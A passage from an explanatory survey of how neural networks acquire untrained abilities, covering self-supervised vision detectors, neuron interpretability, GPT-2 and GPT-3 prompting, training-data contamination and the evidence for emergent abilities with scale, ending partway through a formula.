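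Caron and colleagues found that these networks showed outlines more clearly than transformers trained on labels or convolutional networks did. They suspected that other self-supervised methods would produce outlines too. *Teaching Matters* (2022) supports this by measuring how much the high-attention patches overlap with the correct object masks. Three other self-supervised methods did about as well as DINO. Transformers trained on labels did much worse in their later layers, but the gap was smaller in their early and middle layers. So a network trained on labels may still separate objects from backgrounds, but the separation is harder to see near the output.

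Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) report in *Two Global Crops Suffice* that DINO learns about image content mainly by matching the two large crops, and that the small crops add little at equal compute. Two large crops of a photograph usually share its main object, so a network can match them by representing that object. The choice of photographs probably helped too. ImageNet's collectors gathered pictures of particular objects, so DINO's training data reflected human selection even without the labels.

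### Why these concepts and not others

The common explanation for all five finds, as for addition in language models, is that the concept helps lower the network's loss. Radford and colleagues suggest this for sentiment. Suppose a review has reached "This is the" and the next letter is either the "b" of "best" or the "w" of "worst". With no information about the reviewer's opinion, the network can do no better than give each letter a 50% probability, for a loss of 0.69. If tracking sentiment lets it give one letter 90%, and that letter is right nine times out of ten, the average loss falls to 0.33.

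An explanation like this is easy to make up after the fact, so it should also account for which concepts appeared and which did not. If it is right, a network that predicts sound should have more detectors for things that make recognisable sounds than a network that names scenes. Owens and colleagues counted these detectors and applied the same method to two other networks trained on video without labels.

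| Training task | Object detectors | What they detected |
|---|---|---|
| Name the scene | 117 | 26 for objects with a characteristic sound |
| Predict the sound | 91 | 49 for objects with a characteristic sound, such as people, babies and waterfalls |
| Track image patches through a video | 72 | Often grass, ground and water |
| Estimate the camera's motion | 27 | Similar to the tracking network |

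Objects with a characteristic sound accounted for 54% of the sound network's detectors and 22% of the scene network's. One of the researchers decided which objects counted, which could have introduced some bias, but the difference is large.

In 2017, Owens and colleagues added two experiments with the same method but different training. In one, they trained a network to predict clusters of visual texture instead of clusters of sound. This network rarely developed object detectors, probably because it could predict texture from texture without identifying anything. In the other, they trained the sound network on a video collection with a lot of music, and many units came to detect musical instruments.

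The scene network fits the explanation too. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units detecting each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in photographs, and 0.84 with how often it was the best clue to a scene. Common objects that don't help distinguish scenes got fewer detectors than their frequency would suggest.

Radford and colleagues' network also lacked concepts that mattered little in its training text. It did poorly at judging whether two descriptions of pictures had similar meanings. It performed well on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, but soon stopped improving with more labelled examples. The researchers suggested that this was because product reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere.

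A concept can be useful to a network even if people have no word for it. Owens and colleagues examined a network trained to work out the relative position of image patches and found a unit that responded most strongly to the upper left corner of any picture. Detecting that corner would help with the task, but few people would have thought to look for such a unit. The explanation also can't be used to predict whether a concept will end up in one unit or spread over many.

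### Does the network use the concept?

Researchers usually identify a detector by its correlation with a concept. A unit that activates when a lamp is present might have no effect on the network's answer, because later layers might not use its output. Or it might be responding to something that often appears with lamps, such as a bright patch above a table.

Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by editing images. They removed objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed was among the remaining objects 87% of the time, and the walls 28%. The network's answer therefore depended on the bed, but the experiment did not show that it depended on any particular unit that detected beds.

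Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At +1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, though sometimes with positive sentences. They thought these positive sentences might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment shows that the unit affects what the network writes, which its 92.30% accuracy could not have shown.

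Fixing a unit at a chosen value shows that it can produce an effect, but not how much it matters in ordinary use, since the unit may rarely stay at that value for a whole review. Switching the unit off tests more directly whether the network depends on it, but a small effect is hard to interpret because other units may carry the same information.

Researchers now run both kinds of test on language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models' behaviour using the outputs of individual neurons, which worked about as well as methods that need extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

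### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

By 2023 much of the field had come to doubt that a neuron stands for one concept, despite examples such as the sentiment unit and the face neuron of 2012. The AI developer Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are a poor unit for understanding networks because many respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network to separate the concepts.

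Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the earlier view but rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had interpreted only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model.

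Cammarata's alternative to superposition is that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and gradually comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata also attributes the lack of easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100% were in a version with a changed design and the same size and training data.

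The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata notes that it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an output can be and still count. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a different Qwen model in more detail. Most of its neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the parts of the model they studied, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

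Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", from John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Among the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different ones at different times.

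Even if most neurons are easy to describe, a model may still use too many of them for anyone to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This result is compatible with the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately by labelling neurons.

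## Language models that did tasks from a prompt, 2019 to 2021

Researchers had to test a network's units one by one to find a face detector or a sentiment unit, but with the language models that OpenAI released from 2019, they could write out a task and read the answer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 translated, summarised, answered questions and did sums, although OpenAI had trained them only to predict text. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but the models started a lasting dispute over whether a model is really untrained for a task when its training text contains examples of it.

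### Turning a task into next-word prediction

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The probability that the model gives to a whole text is the product of these predictions:

*p*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

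The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

An ordinary translation system learns the probability of a French sentence given an English one. A system that does many tasks also needs to know which task to do, and this can be specified in the text itself. On the sequence "translate to French, cheese, fromage", a translation system trains only on the loss for "fromage", while a language model trains on the loss for every token, including "fromage". A model that predicted all the tokens as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. Real training might not get close to that point, but in preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

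Web pages seldom contain such tidy sequences, but they do contain looser ones. In one page from GPT-2's training text, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". Learning what tends to follow "in French:" lowers a model's loss on passages like this.

To prompt GPT-2 to translate, OpenAI's researchers gave it several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. To prompt it to summarize a news article, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the text. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's average summary score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so the hint helped it do the task.

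The training set, WebText, consisted of about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. The team hoped the model would gain a range of abilities from varied text containing natural demonstrations of many tasks, and did not assume in advance which tasks those would be.

### GPT-2's results

The table compares GPT-2 with other systems of the time. F1 and ROUGE measure how much the wording of an answer or summary overlaps with a human one, and BLEU does the same for translations. All three run from 0 to 100 here.

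| Task | GPT-2 | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | Nearly 89, the human score, for the best trained system |
| Summaries of news articles (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 32.8 for the best trained system, 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
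| Factual questions (exact match) | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |
| Last word of a long passage | 63.2% | 59.2% for the previous best |

On questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. But it sometimes used simple rules of thumb, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries were barely better than sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues judged its performance on tasks like these far from usable in practice.

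The translation scores were also low, but they surprised the team more because it had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, about one five-hundredth of the amount similar research normally used. GPT-2 did better translating from French into English, probably because it could write fluent English around the few French words it recognised.

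GPT-2 had seen some French, because some remained in its training data, including passages with an English translation alongside. The developers had tried to remove this text, so translation was still not an ability they targeted. Few untargeted abilities have such clear evidence of what the developers intended.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a larger model would be better at picking up a task from its prompt. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest is usually called GPT-3.

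Brown and colleagues distinguished three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. Radford and colleagues had used "zero-shot" more loosely for any test that left the model's parameters unchanged, even when the prompt contained examples, as in their translation test.

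Examples in the prompt often helped a great deal. Translating from French to English, GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. With the same numbers of examples, it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% on trivia questions. The last score matched or beat the best specially trained systems, including one that could look up documents. But on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with examples.

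Smaller models made less use of examples, and sometimes examples made them worse. In one test, models had to give the last word of a passage, and the examples presented this as filling in a blank. These examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%.

### A few-shot prompt, step by step

One of Brown and colleagues' tests moved letters from the end of a word to the front and asked the model for the original word. A shortened prompt, with two examples instead of 100, might look like this:

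```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
engard = garden
dowwin = window
etplan =
```

Before GPT-3 processes a prompt, a program splits it into tokens that average about 0.7 of a word. The model therefore usually receives chunks of several letters and has to infer which letters they contain.

The network then processes the whole prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt were only "etplan =", the continuation could be a number, a line of computer code or almost anything else. The instruction and the two examples make an English word with the same letters far more likely. Attention heads carry information from the earlier lines to the position after the last equals sign. A later section describes the circuit that helps move this information.

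The program adds a likely token to the text and runs the network again, repeating both steps until the answer is complete. In practice, Brown and colleagues kept four candidate answers as the program ran and chose one at the end. Only "planet" counts as correct.

The parameters don't change, so whatever the model has learned about moving letters exists only in the numbers it computes from this prompt, and none of it carries over to a new prompt without the examples.

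GPT-3 solved 4% of these puzzles with no examples, 22% with one example and 38% with 100. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards, though many people would find that at least as easy.

### Arithmetic

Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The model had to give the exact answer. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

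| | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

On five-digit sums, with 50 examples, it solved 9 to 10%. The smaller models did much worse, even with the same number of examples:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
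|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2% | Below 1% | 1% |
| 1.3 billion | 5% | Below 1% | 3% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | 1% | 6% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 8% | 7% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% | 29% |

These are among the scores that later made people talk of thresholds of scale, which the next section covers.

GPT-3 solved about 1,600 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, and copying sums from its training text could explain very few of these correct answers. The team searched that text for the additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found only 17. They found only 2 of the test's 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests a flawed calculation rather than a lookup.

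The search would have missed sums in other formats, such as the columns of an invoice. But memorisation could explain a score of 80% only if those formats covered most of the million possible sums. Memorisation is more plausible for two-digit addition, for which the team did not report a search.

### Whether the training text already contained the task

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described GPT-3 as able to perform tasks "it was not explicitly trained on", which GPT-2 mostly could not do. Wei and colleagues wrote that few-shot tasks are not explicitly included in pre-training. Critics object that web text is full of examples of these tasks. Training on such text doesn't mean developers were targeting these abilities, but it is unclear how much the abilities depend on the examples.

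Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, argues that a model is less likely to develop a skill the more indirectly that skill is connected with prediction. Keeping track of what a character in a story knows, for example, helps indirectly, by making it easier to predict what the character will say next. On this view, sums and translations are fairly easy to learn, since the training text can contain complete examples of them.

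#### Test questions in the training text

One objection to GPT-2's results is that the model may have seen the tests in its training data, WebText. Radford and colleagues looked for runs of eight words that appeared in both WebText and the tests. On average, 3.2% of the runs in common language-modelling tests also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% that appeared in those tests' own training sets. On a test of questions about a passage, the overlap added at most about one point to GPT-2's score of 55.

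Contamination of the training text with test material was a bigger problem for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove this material, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they flagged every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored the model again on the rest. They flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed.

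Many flagged questions were false alarms. In three reading tests, for example, the training text contained the passages but not the questions. But the team found that the training text did contain 132 of the 273 questions from a test of ambiguous pronouns, and left out several other tests because nearly all their material was in the text.

These checks make it unlikely that copied answers explain most of GPT-3's results, but they can't show whether its training text included other examples of the same kinds of task.

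#### Common numbers and rare ones

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for traces of practice in arithmetic. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so they studied three smaller models trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They counted how often each number appeared in it, then compared a model's accuracy on problems containing the most common 10% of numbers with its accuracy on the least common 10%:

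performance gap = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%

The largest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. With two examples in the prompt, it solved 36% of multiplication problems and 88% of addition problems. The gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 78 percentage points for multiplication and 17 for addition. GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, though even the rare numbers in the test appeared millions of times in the Pile, its training data.

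Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model which had learned to multiply should do about equally well with any two-digit number. The gap in GPT-J's accuracy between common and rare numbers is strong evidence that it had no general method of multiplication, but weaker evidence that it memorised the answers. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes problems easier, and a model may represent them more accurately because it has seen them more often. GPT-J's addition looks more like a general skill, because its accuracy was higher and the gap was smaller.

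A comparison with GPT-3 also suggests that the training text matters. GPT-J solved 88% of its addition problems when given two examples, while the GPT-3 model of nearly the same size solved 12% of two-digit additions when given 50 examples. GPT-J's test was somewhat easier, because the second number never exceeded 50, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

#### Invented words and rules

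Tests with invented material make it harder for a model to rely on examples it has seen. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. One prompt defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote "we screeghed at each other for several minutes", supplying a past tense that was not in the prompt. The team reported every attempt, but made only five and judged the sentences themselves.

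The letter puzzles are better evidence because there were 10,000 of each kind and the scoring was strict. GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples, and scrambled words paired with their solutions are probably rare on the web, so Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seemed to learn these tasks from the prompt. They thought its ability to translate must come from pre-training, with the examples mostly showing it which task to do. They left open where most other tasks fall between these two cases.

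Razeghi and colleagues tested a simpler rule by replacing "plus" with the symbol "#", so that GPT-J had to infer from the examples that "#" meant addition. With 16 examples, its accuracy was 26%, compared with 89% when the question used "plus". The result shows that having a skill and recognising when to use it are partly separate, though a larger model might have done better.

#### Removing the translations

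The most direct test is to remove examples of a task from the training text and train the model again. Researchers have done this for translation. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, first measured how much translated text was in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages, though nobody had added translations on purpose. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained such a pair. Some pairs had labels such as "French:", the format researchers use in translation prompts.

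They then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the pairs. In models with 1 billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered zero-shot translation into English from widely spoken languages by 7.4 BLEU. With 8 billion parameters, scores fell by about 2 to 3 BLEU in several tests. The larger models may have needed fewer examples, or learned more from translations that the filter had missed.

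Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a broader filter. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English and one other language after removing every document that mixed the two, about 2% of the text. They then put back either the translations or the documents that switched between languages without translating.

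| Training text | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 |
| Only language-switching documents put back | 12.4 |

The translations made up roughly 0.3% of the text but accounted for most of the difference. Models trained without mixed-language documents often kept the gist of a sentence but lost the details, for example by translating "kids" as the German word for "family". Their performance on other bilingual tasks fell much less. Similarly, *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that models were more likely to translate a word correctly if their training text contained bilingual clues to its meaning.

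Translated text seems to matter less for how a model represents languages internally. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found that models came to represent different languages in similar ways with or without added translations. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model on nine languages without adding any translations. At first the model mostly copied words from the prompt, which works when a word is the same in both languages, such as "ala" ("wing") in Spanish and Italian. After about 11 billion tokens it began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations, and by the end of training it translated 32% of test words correctly. Its training text still contained some accidental translations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can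 learn to translate without any.

A model can therefore learn much of what two languages have in common from separate texts, but small models, at least, need translated examples to translate accurately. None of the experiments that removed such examples from the training data used a model as large as GPT-3. GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM were still not deliberately trained to translate, because the translated examples were in their training data by accident.

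That is changing in newer models. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (October 2026) describes models that translate better after developers deliberately place documents next to their translations in the pre-training data.

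## Plotting abilities against model size, 2022

All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens each, but only the largest could usually add three-digit numbers, so examples in the training text cannot explain the difference. In 2022 researchers plotted scores like these against model size for many tasks. The loss fell smoothly as models grew, but on some tasks the scores stayed at the level of random guessing across several sizes and then rose. These plots became the main evidence for emergent abilities in the narrow sense.

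### Smooth loss, uneven scores

The scaling laws for loss are power laws:

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to small models. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67, and then to 2.38 after another tenfold increase in compute. A developer can therefore estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

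But this loss is an average over every kind of text, so a large change in one skill may barely affect it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing these answers, at a loss of 4.5, to getting them all right. Its average loss falls by only 0.000045, which would be too small to see on a plot.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic compared predicting a model's specific abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. They were mainly concerned that predictable loss makes large models a safer investment, so more companies build them without being able to tell beforehand which abilities, useful or harmful, a new model will have.

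They gave three examples of abrupt gains from other researchers' results. The first was GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The third was a series of Google models that wrote computer programs. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This is the weakest example, because the score and the model size both roughly doubled.

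Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that an ability can go unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. As an example, they asked language models to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task nobody had trained the models for and a use the researchers opposed. Accuracy rose with size, without a jump, to 63% for a model with 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the prompt included race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a larger disparity than COMPAS's 1.92.

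They recommended more computing power for academic researchers, better tools for evaluating models, and more red teaming, in which testers look for harmful behaviour before release. They also wanted governments to monitor deployed systems and companies to try forms of oversight that gave outsiders a say. Finally, they called for a systematic study of abrupt jumps. In their experience, jumps affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. Nobody knew what caused them or whether there were any warning signs.

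### BIG-bench and its two measures

Srivastava and colleagues published BIG-bench in June 2022. It tested models of many sizes on the same tasks, which made it possible to plot abilities against size. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by a BIG-bench contributor, describes models ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, with human experts for comparison. Larger models did better but still scored poorly compared with people. Performance tended to improve gradually on tasks that relied on knowledge or memorisation. Sudden improvements were more common on tasks with several steps, or with brittle scoring, where a small change in an answer could greatly change the score.

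The project used two measures to describe how scores changed with size, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas. List the models' scores from the smallest model to the largest, and let *d* stand for the steps between neighbouring scores. Let *I* be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Then:

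linearity = *I* / √(mean of *d*²)

breakthroughness = *I* / √(median of *d*²)

A single large step raises the mean a lot but has little effect on the median, so it lowers linearity and leaves breakthroughness high. The table shows the calculation for three sets of four models.

| Scores, smallest model first | Steps | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 30, 30, 30 | 90 / 30 = 3.0 | 90 / 30 = 3.0 |
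| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 5, 10, 70 | 85 / 40.9 = 2.1 | 85 / 10 = 8.5 |
| 5, 60, 20, 90 | 55, −40, 70 | 85 / 56.3 = 1.5 | 85 / 55 = 1.5 |

The scores in the middle row come from Berti and colleagues, who consider them a discontinuous jump. Researchers have no agreed cutoff for breakthroughness, and others have required a value above 100. The measure is also very sensitive to small differences among the weaker models. Scores of 9, 10, 11 and 90 give a breakthroughness of 81 instead of 8.5, although the final step is only slightly larger.

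More seriously, both formulas use the order of the models' sizes but not the gaps between them. If a developer trains three small models and one enormous one, even a steady improvement can look like a breakthrough.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) avoids part of this problem by plotting scores against how well each model predicts text. It compares 12 BIG-bench tasks that improved steadily with six that showed breakthroughs. Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss) fell below 8, or a loss of about 2.1. Accuracy on the other tasks rose gradually.

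### Wei and colleagues' thresholds

Wei and colleagues gathered results that others had published for several families of language models. Each point in their plots is a separately trained model, with its training compute on the horizontal axis and its score on one task on the vertical axis. They called an ability emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above chance.

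For the models they compared, the training compute is close to this product:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, this gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 2.3 × 10²². The table lists the smallest model at which each ability was judged to have appeared, or each technique to have begun to help. LaMDA is from Google, Chinchilla is from DeepMind, and FLAN is a version of LaMDA that Google trained further on tasks written as instructions.

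| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
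| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Relating words such as "north" to positions in a text grid | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Technique: training on instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
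| Technique: chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Technique: asking a model how likely its own answer is to be true | Anthropic's model | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |

The thresholds mark where scores begin to rise, and a model at its threshold can still be unreliable. At the threshold for three-digit addition, 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 got only 8% of the sums right. For seven of the nine abilities in the table, the threshold is the largest model in its family, so the evidence for a jump in that family is a single point. There is no larger model to show whether the score then levels off, keeps climbing or falls.

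Wei and colleagues also sorted BIG-bench's tasks by hand, counting 210. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks. They called another 67 emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. No model beat chance on 45 others, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. Quanta Magazine, by contrast, reported that most tasks improved smoothly. Part of the difference may come from what counts as "near chance", which Wei and colleagues acknowledged was subjective, though two of them agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

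"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Tasks involving analogies, word meanings and emotions had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, even though some of the best-known examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. The form of a test seems to matter as much as its subject. BIG-bench's "simple arithmetic" is listed among the tasks that improved smoothly with model size, while its "modified arithmetic" is listed as emergent. TruthfulQA appears in the paper's table of emergence thresholds, but scores on the BIG-bench version were above chance and did not correlate with model size.

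The number of examples in the prompt can also matter. No model beat chance on a BIG-bench task called "cycled letters", yet GPT-3 solved 38% of the letter-moving puzzles that Brown and colleagues gave it with 100 examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues used two examples for their BIG-bench curves, so an ability that seems absent on such a plot may just be hard to bring out with a short prompt.

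### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples in a few-shot prompt include the steps between question and answer. One might read: "Ana buys 3 packs of 4 pens and loses 2. 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10. The answer is 10." The model then tends to write out steps for the new question before answering it. Unlike the scratchpad experiment, this involves no further training.

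*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting raised scores only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. The gains were larger on more complicated problems. In Wei and colleagues' plot for LaMDA, the technique overtakes ordinary prompting at about 10²³ FLOPs.

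This kind of threshold differs from one for an ability such as addition, because the plot measures the benefit of a technique, which can be zero or negative even when the underlying ability is improving. LaMDA models below the threshold could already solve some word problems and write sentences that looked like reasoning, but their steps were not accurate enough to help.

It is also unclear how much of the threshold comes from size. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) suggests that the quality of the training data matters too, and that training on computer code may help models reason in steps. If so, a smaller model with more suitable data could benefit from the technique, and the threshold of 100 billion parameters would apply to the models of 2022 but not to models in general.

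### The Word in Context case

In the Word in Context test, a model might have to decide whether "bank" has the same meaning in "she sat on the bank of the river" and "she paid the money into the bank". Random guessing gets half the answers right.

GPT-3 got 49.4% right with 32 examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task, and none worked well. GPT-3 was weak at other tasks that require comparing two passages, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers suspected that the model's design was part of the reason.

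When GPT-3 processes a word, its attention heads can draw on earlier text but not later text, so it processes the first sentence without access to the second. A bidirectional model, trained on a different objective such as filling in missing words, can use the text on both sides of every word. BERT-Large, a much smaller bidirectional model, scored 69.6% on Word in Context, although it had trained on examples of the task. Brown and colleagues proposed building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3, and thought it might do better on comparisons.

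At first, results were consistent with this suspicion. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which also read from left to right, was trained with more compute than GPT-3 but did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Google then trained PaLM, another left-to-right model, at three sizes. Wei and colleagues reported that performance jumped between the 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times as much. The largest PaLM beat chance without the change of architecture that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

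Comparing the two PaLM models gives better evidence than comparing PaLM with GPT-3. The two PaLM models differed in size but had much the same training data and number of training tokens, while PaLM and GPT-3 were trained on different data, with PaLM using more than twice as many tokens. The result shows that a model could beat chance without a bidirectional design. A bidirectional model might still have managed the task at a smaller size, but nobody ran that comparison at GPT-3's scale.

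The case is a reason to be cautious about negative results. Brown and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for the failure, an example of a different design that succeeded, and a model larger than almost any before it, but the failure at 175 billion parameters did not mean that the same kind of model would fail at 540 billion.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

#### Too few sizes

The curves are based on few models. Wei and colleagues list 13 sizes of LaMDA and eight of GPT-3, but only four each of Gopher and Chinchilla and three of PaLM. Of those listed, the largest Gopher model used 43 times as much training compute as the second largest, and the largest Chinchilla model used 66 times as much.

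GPT-3's three-digit addition shows how much such a gap can hide. Suppose the true relationship is a smooth S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

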